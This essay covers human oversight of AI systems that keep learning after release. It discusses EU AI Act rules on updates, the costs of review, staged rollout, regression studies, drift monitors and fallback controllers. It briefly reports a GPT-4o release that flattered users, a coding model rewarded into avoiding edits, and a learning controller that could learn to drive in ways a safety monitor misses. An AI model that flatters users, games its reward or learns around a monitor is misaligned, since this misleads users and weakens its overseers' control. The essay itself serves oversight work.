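The European Union's AI Act covers decisions and updates in separate articles. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or override its output, and stop it. These are mostly powers over decisions, so a hospital could have all of them without anyone being able to refuse an update. For systems that continue to learn, Article 15 also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort later inputs, as they did in Adam and colleagues' simulated hospital records.

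The Act controls updates mainly through the idea of a *substantial modification*. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition, which covers a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A *conformity assessment* is the procedure for establishing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment.

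Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 confirms that this includes a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". European law therefore allows both a change plan and self-updating within bounds.

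It is less clear how anyone can tell in advance what a system will learn. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that a developer might calculate how far a given amount of extra training could change a model's behaviour, but they know of no technique for doing this and doubt that one will appear soon. They explain that nobody can generally anticipate the changes in deep learning and many similar methods before seeing the new data.

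Their objection is strong if the Act requires a developer to predict each change, but much weaker if the developer may instead set limits and reject any update that falls outside them. In the FDA's example, the developer cannot predict the retrained model's parameters but knows how many unstable patients it must detect. The Act's reference to performance seems to permit this approach, which depends on testing each update before it takes effect. A system that changes its rule as soon as new data arrive would need some other safeguard.

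Regulators have had little chance to settle the matter, because the main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Date the main requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

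A type of system already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. The recital explaining this does not mention learning, so a developer whose product learns in service should find out whether years of small updates could add up to a significant change in design.

Aircraft and machinery are handled separately. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under aviation law. The 2026 regulation treats machinery similarly, directing the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules. Those requirements must apply by August 2, 2028.

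These routes do not yet provide a way to approve an aircraft system that learns in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen in service, and leaves online learning for later. The FAA took a similar position that year.

One possible tool is continuous auditing, which the standards body ETSI covers in its specification TS 104 008. Assessors keep checking whether a system meets its requirements while it operates, instead of relying on one assessment before release. This suits a system whose decision rule keeps changing. However, if updates take effect before they are audited, people can use the audit to decide whether to switch the system off, but not to block an update beforehand. The audit also protects nobody unless someone has the authority to act on a bad result.

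### What a delay costs

Reviewing an update takes time, and the old rule may harm people while they wait for a better one. A simple example shows how to weigh this risk against the risk of updating with too little review.

Suppose a service handles 1,000 cases a day, and its present rule harms 2 people a day. A proposed update has a 90 percent chance of being good, in which case it would harm 1 person a day, and a 10 percent chance of being bad, in which case it would harm 10. If the service adopts the update unchecked, the average daily harm is

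0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

This is slightly better than keeping the old rule, but the advantage depends heavily on the estimated risk of a bad update. If that risk were 12 percent, the average would be 2.08, and the service would do better never to update.

Now suppose a review passes every good update and stops 80 percent of bad ones. When it stops an update, the old rule stays in force. The average daily harm after the review is

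0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10) = 1.26

Over 100 days, immediate adoption harms 190 people on average. A review that takes d days harms 2 people a day while it lasts and 1.26 a day afterwards:

2d + 1.26 × (100 − d) = 126 + 0.74d

This is below 190 if d is less than about 86, so the service could spend most of the period reviewing the update and still do better than if it adopted it immediately.

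That result assumes that a bad update stays in force for the full 100 days. If staff can detect it and restore the old rule, immediate adoption becomes much safer. Suppose they do so t days after it takes effect. Each of those days costs 8 extra harms, and the chance of a bad update is 10 percent, so the average cost is 0.8 harms for each day of delay in detection. The review prevents 80 percent of this, or 0.64. On the other side, each day of review has a 90 percent chance of holding back a good update that would have spared one person, an average cost of 0.9. The review is therefore worthwhile if

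0.9d < 0.64t, or d < 0.71t

| Time to detect and reverse a bad update | Average harms with immediate adoption | Average harms with a 5-day review | Longest worthwhile review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not within 100 days | 190.0 | 129.7 | 86 days |
| 30 days | 134.0 | 119.3 | 21 days |
| 10 days | 118.0 | 116.1 | 7 days |
| 1 day | 110.8 | 114.7 | 17 hours |

(The formula holds when staff reverse the update before the 100 days end, so the first row comes from the earlier calculation.)

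Fast rollback can thus replace much of a slow review, which is the best argument for self-updating. The argument is stronger if the old rule is getting worse. Suppose a new disease makes the old rule harm 6 people a day, while the figures for the update stay the same. Each day of review now causes 4.5 extra harms, and a bad update causes only 4 more harms a day than the old rule. If detection takes 10 days, the longest worthwhile review drops from 7 days to about 17 hours.

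Bad updates are hard to detect quickly in a small service, though. With 20 cases a day, the original rule harms one person every 25 days on average, and a bad update harms one every 5 days. Staff could easily go the first week after a bad update without seeing anyone harmed, or attribute the first case of harm to chance. Detection takes even longer when the harm appears months after the decision, as it might with a missed cancer.

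Rolling back an update also restores only the old rule. It can't help the people already harmed, and records made under the bad rule stay in the data unless somebody removes them, so the next update may learn from them. The calculation treats all harms as equal and counts only averages. An organisation that could not accept even one day of a bad update, such as an airline, should require a review no matter how quickly it could restore the old version.

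### Using different arrangements in one system

A developer can use different arrangements for different kinds of update. A hospital's admissions program, for instance, could adjust its alert threshold automatically as long as it flags between 18 and 22 percent of patients. The developer could retrain the model every three months under a change plan, with separate tests for patients who have no laboratory results. A new use, such as deciding which patients can go home, would need fresh approval.

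The threshold and the model still affect the same patients, so their updates can interfere with each other. If a retrained model gives everyone higher risk scores, the automatic threshold will rise to keep the number of alerts steady, and staff may not notice the change. The developer should pause the automatic adjustment while it releases a new model, and the hospital should name someone who can keep it paused.

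## Checking an update before it takes effect

A person who holds the gate on updates needs evidence that the new rule is better than the one it would replace. Developers usually collect this evidence in stages, so that a bad rule is likely to fail before it reaches many people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such stages for controllers that learn by trial and error, and *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) does the same for changes to a model or to the software and hardware that run it. With one step added at the start, the procedure is:

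1. *Fix the comparison.* The developer and the approver write down the tests and pass marks before anyone has results.
2. *Replay past cases.* The developer runs the new rule on stored cases and compares its actions with the old rule's.
3. *Run the new rule in parallel.* The new rule receives live cases and the system records what it would have done, while the old rule continues to act. Engineers call this *shadow mode*, and hospitals call it a *silent trial*.
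4. *Release it to a small share.* The new rule acts on perhaps 5 percent of cases, which engineers call a *canary release*.
5. *Widen or reverse.* If the results meet the pass marks, the share grows in steps. Otherwise the old rule takes back all the cases.

### Fixing the comparison

Passing a test is weak evidence that an update is good if the developer chose the pass mark after seeing the results, because a developer with twenty measures will nearly always find one that improved. Repeated attempts also make a pass less reliable. If a test wrongly passes 5 percent of bad versions and a developer submits five bad versions in turn, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The approver therefore needs to know how many versions failed before this one.

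The tests should also cover the update as a whole. According to OpenAI, the version of GPT-4o that flattered users combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. None of the company's release tests measured flattery. OpenAI has since promised to block releases when its testers have doubts, even if the scores look good.

### New errors and the people who know the old ones

Suppose a program that recommends drug doses is right in 90 of 100 cases, and an update raises this to 94. Of the 6 remaining errors, 2 are old and 4 are new. One doctor has learned to recognise exactly the old 10 errors and corrects them all, so doctor and program together used to get all 100 cases right. After the update the doctor still corrects the 2 old errors but has no reason to doubt the 4 new ones, and the total falls to 96. (The doctor may also go on checking the 8 cases that the update fixed,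 which wastes time but does no harm.)

Other doctors will have learned to catch fewer of the old errors. A doctor who catches a share s of them gets 90 + 10s cases right before the update and 94 + 2s after it.

| Share of old errors the doctor catches | Correct with the old rule | Correct with the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 94 |
| Half | 95 | 95 |
| All | 100 | 96 |

The update helps doctors who caught fewer than half of the old errors and harms those who caught more, at least until they learn to catch the new errors. An approver who sees only that accuracy rose from 90 to 94 percent can't tell which group the hospital's doctors are in.

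Players in the box game that Bansal and colleagues ran in 2019 lost money for this reason when a more accurate program made new errors. The researchers measure the *compatibility* of an update as the share of the old rule's correct answers that the new rule also gets right. In the dosing example it is 86/90, or 96 percent. For a single user, they define an update as compatible if it adds no new errors in the cases where that user trusts the program. A developer with thousands of users cannot track when each one trusts the program, so the overall score is more practical.

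Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a remedy that works during training. Ordinary training minimises a loss L, which grows with the model's errors. Their version minimises

L + λD

where D is the same loss counted only over cases that the old model got right. With λ = 1, an error on one of those cases costs twice as much as an error elsewhere. In tests on predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but a high degree of compatibility cost more.

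An approver can also cap the rate of new errors directly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work by Xie and colleagues that sets the cap at zero or at a fixed constant. A cap of zero is too strict for most purposes, because it would block an update that fixes 500 errors and introduces one, but it may be right for a narrow class of errors, such as tenfold overdoses.

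### New errors in recent model releases

Bansal and colleagues trained their prediction models first on 200 examples and then on 5,000, a bigger jump than in most routine retraining, so the models' low compatibility scores might exaggerate the problem. But researchers have since found many new errors in real releases of language models.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two pairs of small models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, asking each version every question ten times. Repetition matters because a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

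| Update | Change in accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% |

The losses clustered by subject. The newer Llama got worse at physics and the newer Qwen got worse at law, although both improved overall. The evidence of losses is weaker for Qwen than for Llama, because randomly shuffling the version labels could have produced as many losses as Cacioli found for Qwen.

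Cacioli also found that a single attempt at each question would have missed 42 percent of the questions on which Llama had reliably changed, and that a quarter of the changes it flagged would have been unreliable. Three attempts at each question would have been enough for a fairly dependable comparison, so an approver can reasonably insist on three.

The number of new errors can also depend on how an organisation uses the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines language models that judge whether search results are relevant. Upgrading from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 produced a regression rate of 4.8 percent with one prompt and 11.5 percent with another. An organisation therefore has to repeat the comparison with its own prompts and cases, even if the supplier has published good results.

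If the system could detect its likely new errors, it could send those cases to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several warning signs on five updates to small models. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions. For programming tasks, a measure of how far the old and new models' predictions diverged more often added useful information, but no single sign worked best throughout.

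Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10 percent of cases back to the old model. In one test this caught 29 percent of the new errors and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In another it caught 31 percent but did not clearly improve overall accuracy, because the old model got some cases wrong that the new one had right. This fallback needs its own test, and an approver should not accept it as a substitute for looking at the new errors.

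### Replay and parallel running

A replay can cover thousands of cases in an afternoon, but it tests only what the stored cases contain. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that staff added to the company's programming agent in April 2026 to shorten its answers. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained about the agent's work, staff removed its instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. They withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

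Another change was meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. The bug affected only sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public receives.

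Parallel running tests a system on cases missing from the stored data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which children will need surgery for a blockage. On images held back from the original collection, its AUC was 0.90. The team then ran it on new patients for five months without showing its predictions to their doctors. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the program classified every kidney as blocked.

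The main cause of the low AUC was the format of the image files. The program had learned from processed JPEG files, while the new images were PNG files. Saving them as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 on a second group of new patients. The researchers had first suspected that the new patients were younger and that more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for these differences hardly helped. The program was new rather than an update, but an updated version can fail in the same way if a hospital has replaced its scanners or software since the developer collected the data.

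Parallel running shows what the new rule would do, but not what effects its actions would have. If the heating controller had tested its gain of 141 in parallel, the record would have shown the valve opening fully at a shortfall of 0.7 °C. It would not have shown the temperature swinging, because the old gain would still have controlled the real valve.

Testing an update with its output hidden from staff does not show how they would respond to the new advice. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a study in which researchers hid a program's findings from radiologists, partly to prevent the radiologists from relying on it too much. This precaution protected patients, but it also meant the study could not measure the risk of over-reliance.

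*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found wide variation in how researchers conduct and report silent trials, and no formal guidance for them in healthcare. The term "silent trial" therefore guarantees little by itself, and an approver should ask how many cases the trial covered, how long it lasted and who established the right answers.

### Releasing to a small share

A small release is the first test of the new rule's consequences. Suppose an update introduces a serious failure in 1 percent of cases, the service handles 1,000 cases a day, and staff hear about each failure five days after it happens. If the new rule handles every case, 10 people a day suffer the failure, and an average of about 51 will have suffered it by the time the first report arrives. If the rule handles only 5 percent of cases, that average is between 3 and 4.

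This protection works even if nobody predicted the fault. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. Cloudflare explains that a file lists the traits the model uses. On November 18, 2025, a change to a database's permissions doubled the size of this file. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, writes that the file then went to all the machines in the network (quoted in Willison, 2025). It exceeded a size limit in the machines' software, and the software failed.

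The disruption lasted about two hours and ten minutes, according to *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing such failures. Nobody had intended to change how the model judged requests, so a staged release has to include the files and settings that a rule depends on, as well as the rule.

The service should choose at random which cases go to the new rule, and compare them with cases that the old rule handles on the same days. If the old rule's figures come from last month, a change in the weather or in the patients may look like an effect of the update. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that when conditions are changing, the change may already have corrupted the new version. A dosing program retrained during an outbreak may do well in a small release that week and badly once the outbreak ends. Testing the new version on cases from before the outbreak would help expose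 this.

Some systems cannot divide their work between the old and new rules. A house has one boiler, and a robot usually has one set of motors. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes running a robot's new component in a simulator alongside the real machine, though the evidence is only as reliable as the simulator. The owner of the house could instead try the new gain on one mild day with the caretaker present.

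### How many clean cases are enough

A trial without failures does not prove that failures are impossible. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n cases without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who may be tempted to call a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

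To show that a dosing program makes a dangerous recommendation less than once in 1,000 cases, a hospital needs about 3,000 cases with no such recommendation. At 500 cases a week, that takes six weeks. If one dangerous recommendation occurs, the hospital needs about 4,740 cases in total, which takes nine and a half weeks.

Many services collect cases more slowly. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers ran a program silently on all admissions to a children's hospital's heart services and collected 1,052 cases in six months. At that rate, 3,000 cases would take about 17 months.

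A program that updates every week has changed six times by the time the hospital has its 3,000 cases. Each version has handled only 500, and 500 cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 167. All 3,000 cases together give some evidence about the updating process, but they can't rule out that last night's version is much worse than the others.

Replaying past cases through the new version can recover some of the evidence lost in an update. Suppose the hospital has 3,000 past cases with known good outcomes, and the new version recommends the same dose as before in 2,940 of them. Any failures must be among the other 60, which a pharmacist could review in a day or two. If all 60 new doses are acceptable, the new version also has 3,000 cases without a known failure. This works only if the old cases still resemble current patients and the developer has not used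 them for training or for choosing between versions. The pharmacist's opinion of a dose that no patient received is also weaker evidence than an outcome.

Applying a new rule to only a small share of cases lengthens the wait. If a service handles 1,000 cases a day and applies the rule to 5 percent of them, it covers 50 a day and would need 60 days to reach 3,000 clean cases. If it raises the share to 25 percent after 10 days, it would reach 3,000 after 20 days, and 2,500 of those cases would come after the rule had passed its first test.

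The cases also need to be independent. A program may make no errors on three hundred scans from one hospital's machine because it works well with that machine, which is weak evidence that it will work at a hospital with a different one.

### What the approver needs to see

*Assessing Policy Updates* reports an experiment on how people judge a change to a program's decision rule. In it, 280 people corrected a program that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the program switched to whichever of several ready-made versions best matched the person's corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told everyone that an update could make the program worse.

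Some participants saw both versions on the grid they had just corrected. When the update was harmful overall, only 42.0 percent of them chose the better version. Others saw a grid on which the two versions' scores differed most, and 72.7 percent of them chose correctly. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so an approver's satisfaction with a demonstration is a poor sign of its value.

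The participants were not experts, and the researchers could find the most revealing grid because they knew how to score every outcome. A hospital often can't score a recommendation that exactly, but it can still sort cases by how far the two recommended doses differ and show the approver the largest differences in both directions.

Before signing, an approver should have:

- a plain description of what changed, including training data, thresholds and stored instructions;
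- the numbers of errors fixed and introduced, for all cases and for each group that might fare differently;
- the cases in which the old and new rules differ most;
- the number of cases in each stage, the failure rate they can rule out, and the number of earlier versions that failed;
- any doubts the testers raised, and a list of what nobody tested;
- the time it takes to restore the old rule, and the result of a trial restoration.

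The last item may require more than a copy of the old model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out that a model may depend on particular definitions and transformations of its data, which staff would have to restore along with it. If the update changed the units in which the dosing program receives a laboratory result, the old model could misread every result after a rollback.

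### How approval becomes a formality

If 1 update in 50 is bad, an approver who approves every update will be right 98 percent of the time. With weekly updates, a bad one arrives about once a year, and the approver may not find out that it was bad. People who rarely see errors tend to stop looking for them, as the experiments on targeting advice suggested. An approver of updates also gets even less practice than an operator who sees hundreds of decisions a day.

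The organisation can make it harder for an approver to check updates properly. If the developer has already announced a release date, it is harder to refuse an update than to approve it. The approver may also have seen only tests that the developer chose. If six weeks of evidence are needed but an update arrives every week, a careful approver would have to refuse nearly all of them. The organisation then has to update less often, approve the update method and its limits in advance, or openly accept weaker evidence. Otherwise the approver will probably start approving updates without the required evidence.

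Some precautions take little effort. The approver should be able to choose some of the test cases and should record a reason for each approval. The organisation can also occasionally submit an update with a known fault, in a test environment where it can't reach patients, to see whether the approver catches it. A few such tests can reveal inattention, but passing them doesn't prove that an approver is careful. An approver who catches all 10 planted faults might still, at 95 percent confidence, miss as many as 26 percent of such faults in the long run.

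## Monitoring the system and intervening

No test catches every bad update before release, and a rule that worked well can stop working when boilers, patients or sensors change. Someone therefore has to monitor the system while it is in use and be able to intervene.

### What to watch

A supervisor can watch the process the system controls, its decisions, or the rule behind them. In the heated house, these are the room temperature, the valve opening and the gain. Any one of these can look normal while another is going wrong.

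Suppose a pipe in the house slowly clogs. The controller compensates by opening the valve wider, so the rooms cool only slightly. The weekly updates then raise the gain, which removes much of the remaining temperature drop. The temperature falls noticeably only when the valve can open no further. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way until it is too late to control, and recommended that the automatic system also monitor its variables for unusual movements. Learning hides the failure further because the rule also adapts to it.

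| What to watch | In the heated house | A fault it reveals | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process | Room temperature | A dead boiler | A clogging pipe, while the controller can still compensate |
| The decisions | Valve opening | A clogging pipe | A gain that is too high, while the weather is steady |
| The rule | The gain and the size of each update | A jump in the gain from 46 to 141 | A dead boiler, until the next weekly update |

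Operators may also mistake a correct decision for an error. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a learning controller for the cooling plants of large buildings. In some cases the main supply water had an upper limit of 45 °F, and the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main supply to exactly 45 °F. An operator who saw only the setting might have thought it breached the limit. If a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water at 47 °F until the controller adapted.

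Staff have to test what a neural network has learned because they cannot interpret its parameters the way a technician can read the gain of a heating controller. BCOOLER's developers changed one setting at a time, such as a chiller's temperature by 0.5 °F, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change that engineers expected. In early versions, changing the settings had no effect on the predictions. The predictions were still accurate on the recorded data because the old controller had hardly varied the settings, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed the fault.

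### Detecting a change in performance

Many monitors work by counting errors. A standard example is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues published in 2004. *Drift* is a change in the data, or in what the right answers are, that makes a trained model less accurate. The method has five steps:

1. *Count the errors.* When the right answer to a case becomes known, the monitor compares it with the system's answer and recalculates the error rate p over all n cases so far.
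2. *Estimate the chance variation.* The standard deviation of the error rate is s = √(p(1 − p)/n).
3. *Remember the best result.* The monitor stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min.
4. *Warn.* If p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, the monitor starts to store cases for a possible update.
5. *Declare drift.* If p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, a new model replaces the old one and the count starts again.

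The multipliers are usually set to 2 and 3, and *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) uses these values with a minimum of 30 cases. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes what happens at the two levels.

Suppose a program has made 40 errors in 400 cases. Its error rate p is then 0.10 and the standard error s is 0.015, so the warning level is 0.130 and the drift level is 0.145. An update then doubles the error rate to 20 percent. On average, p + s reaches the warning level after about 73 more cases and the drift level after about 180. By then the program has made about 36 errors since the update, 18 more than under the old rule. If the service handles 20 cases a day and each outcome takes a month to become known, staff learn of the drift about 39 days after the update.

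A longer record makes the alarm slower because the old results dilute the new errors. After 4,000 cases with a 10 percent error rate, the same bad update would take about 420 more cases to trigger the alarm. Some later detectors avoid this by using only recent cases.

Frequent updates can also make a decline hard to detect or trace. If the count restarts with every nightly update and the service handles 20 cases a day, the count never reaches the 30 cases the monitor needs to run a test. If the count continues across updates, the monitor can detect a decline but can't identify which update caused it. The simplest solution is to keep one continuous count and record the version of the rule with every case, so that staff can look for the update responsible afterwards.

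DDM also needs the correct answers. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes monitoring performance as impractical when those answers arrive late. Staff can instead check whether the system's recent inputs or outputs differ from earlier ones. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, note that such checks can find a change before accuracy suffers but give more false alarms.

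A detector that works for right-or-wrong answers may be useless for a controller, whose errors vary in size. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) compared detectors on a program that forecasts the workload of cloud computers. In four scenarios with changing conditions, the well-known detectors DDM and ADWIN never raised an alarm, while a third, Page-Hinkley, raised one in each. Buyers of a monitor for a control system should ask to see it detect a deliberately introduced fault.

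An alarm also doesn't identify the right response. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* points out that most research assumes the response should be to retrain, as DDM does in its last step. But a broken sensor can raise the error rate just as a real change does, and if the system is then retrained, it learns the fault, as happened with the dead boiler. When an alarm triggers retraining automatically, whoever sets its threshold has update authority.

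### How many alarms are false

Suppose a monitor checks a system once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, and 0.1 percent of the checks raise a false alarm. Over 30 days, that makes

1,440 × 30 × 0.001 = 43.2

or about 43 false alarms. If the system makes one harmful update a month and the monitor always catches it, only 1 alarm in 44 is real. At 20 minutes each, the false ones take more than 14 hours of staff time. An operator who has dismissed the last 40 alarms has good reason to expect that the next one is false too.

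One way to reduce false alarms is to sound the alarm only after two bad checks in a row. This delays the alarm by a minute and, if errors were independent, would reduce false alarms to about one every two years. But errors are rarely independent, since a stuck sensor will still be stuck a minute later. If half of the false alarms last into the next check, about 22 a month remain. A higher threshold also helps, but the monitor then misses more real faults or detects them later.

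It is often better to set the frequency of checks by how often the thing being checked changes. The temperature of a process may need a check every minute, but a rule that changes once a week needs a test only when it changes. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 tests, 52 tests a year would give one false alarm in about 19 years. Alarms from these tests should go to someone who can stop the learning or reverse the update, because an operator who can only override actions cannot fix the cause.

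### Four ways to intervene

Someone who discovers a problem can override an action, stop the learning, roll back the rule, or change what the system learns towards.

| Intervention | In the heated house | What it leaves in place | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override an action | Close the valve by hand | The rule, which will act the same way next time | The operator |
| Stop the learning | Turn off the weekly update | The current rule, good or bad | The operator |
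| Roll back the rule | Reset the gain to 46.1 | The data and the method that produced the bad rule | The maintainer or developer, and the operator if a tested earlier version is ready |
| Change what the system learns towards | Change the permitted shortfall | The current rule, until the next update | The developer, with the deploying organisation's approval |

After the boiler repair, closing the valve by hand stops the overheating only for that day, because the gain is still 141. An override can even make the problem worse if the system later trains on it.

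Stopping the learning prevents another bad update but also keeps the system from correcting the last one, so the gain stays at 141 instead of slowly falling.

Rollback on its own can fail too. Suppose the boiler had stayed broken for the first three days of the fifth week, and the technician had then repaired it and reset the gain to 46.1 but left the learning on. The average shortfall for the week would have been 4.8 °C (three days at 10 °C and four at about 0.9 °C), so the next update would have raised the gain by about 43, to 89. The technician should stop the learning, restore the old gain, remove the bad days from the records, and only then turn the learning back on.

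Changing the system's training objective affects every later update. Cursor's staff made this kind of change when they revised the reward that had taught their coding model to avoid edits. Such a change is too slow for an emergency, and it involves a judgement about what the system is for, which the developer should not make alone.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tests software that makes some of these choices automatically. After a rollback, the software enters a hold during which it normally cannot retrain. If corrupted data caused the rollback, the hold lasts until the data recover or a long time limit expires. If the new model performed badly, an emergency can end the hold early. When the scoring penalized retraining no more than a single wrong prediction, the software did better on 11 of 13 data streams without its trial stage for new models, and therefore without rollback. With higher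 penalties for retraining, the full version beat three simpler policies on four streams, but only within a limited range of penalties. The scoring treated all errors as equally bad, so these results are a poor guide for a system in which one error could kill someone.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates oversight into layers, which agrees with the division of roles in the table. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects a single report, a system designer watches for drift over many cases and retrains the program, and a compliance officer can order retraining after reports from patients. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. An operator may not understand a learned rule well enough to choose a better one, but stopping the learning for a day requires little understanding and usually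 does little harm. But a process that changes so fast that yesterday's rule is already dangerous needs a fallback.

### Fallback controllers

Engineers originally proposed the *Simplex architecture* to test complex new controllers safely and to update controllers while they were running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). In this architecture, a high-performance controller, which may learn, normally runs the process. When the process gets close to a safety limit, a monitor hands control to a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance.

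The fallback does not have to do the job well. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the fallback in the system that prevents fighter aircraft from hitting the ground as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. Simplex is attractive mainly because engineers can concentrate their proofs on the monitor and the fallback, which stay the same when the learning controller changes. In principle, a bad update then reduces performance but not safety.

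The monitor has to switch early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a server room must stay below 30 °C, the temperature can rise by 1 °C a minute, and the fallback needs 4 minutes to stop the rise. The monitor must switch at

30 − 4 × 1 = 26 °C

Two years later, deposits have built up in the heat exchanger and the fallback needs 6 minutes. The monitor still switches at 26 °C, as designed, and the room reaches 32 °C. If the temperature sensor has also drifted and reads 1 °C too low, the room reaches 33 °C.

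Luo and colleagues report that chillers lose capacity over months to years as scale, dirt and corrosion build up, and that temperature sensors drift from their original settings. A learning controller may adapt to these changes and keep the plant running smoothly while the fixed safety limits go out of date. The deploying organisation should therefore test the fallback regularly, recalculate the limits after any change to the equipment, and have someone approve each new limit.

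*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation, so engineers can use fallbacks that are hard to verify in advance. In one of its case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. But a check during operation still depends on predicting how the aircraft will move, so it can go out of date in the same way.

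Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the fallback stays in control forever and nothing corrects the controller that failed. Their version retrains the failed controller during operation and then returns control to it. This is useful for a rover that nobody can reach, but it also means that an update made just after a near-failure takes effect without a person's approval. When a person is available, they should decide whether the learning controller resumes.

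The learning controller may also learn from the monitor. In *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022) simulated a car turning left across oncoming traffic. An emergency braking system took over when a collision was otherwise unavoidable, and each takeover counted against the controller, which encouraged it to drive without needing emergency braking. The researchers switched the learning off after training. If learning had continued and the monitor had missed some kinds of dangerous driving, the controller might have learned to drive that way, since no takeover would have counted against it.

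Switching suddenly from one controller to the other can also cause problems. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes mixing the two controllers' outputs in changing proportions instead.

### When a person is too slow

A person can prevent harm only if

time to detect + time to respond + time for the response to work < time to harm

Suppose an alarm sounds 1 minute after a fault. The operator takes 2 minutes to reach the screen, 10 to work out what is happening and 1 to act, and the plant takes 6 minutes to respond, for a total of 20 minutes. Ten minutes of thought is not excessive, since Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

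| Fault | Time to harm | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The load on a group of AI servers jumps | Seconds to minutes | Automatic |
| A server room loses part of its cooling | Perhaps 15 minutes | Automatic at first, to give the operator more time |
| A bad update makes a house overheat | Several hours | The caretaker, if awake |
| A pipe clogs | Months | The technician, if someone is tracking the valve |

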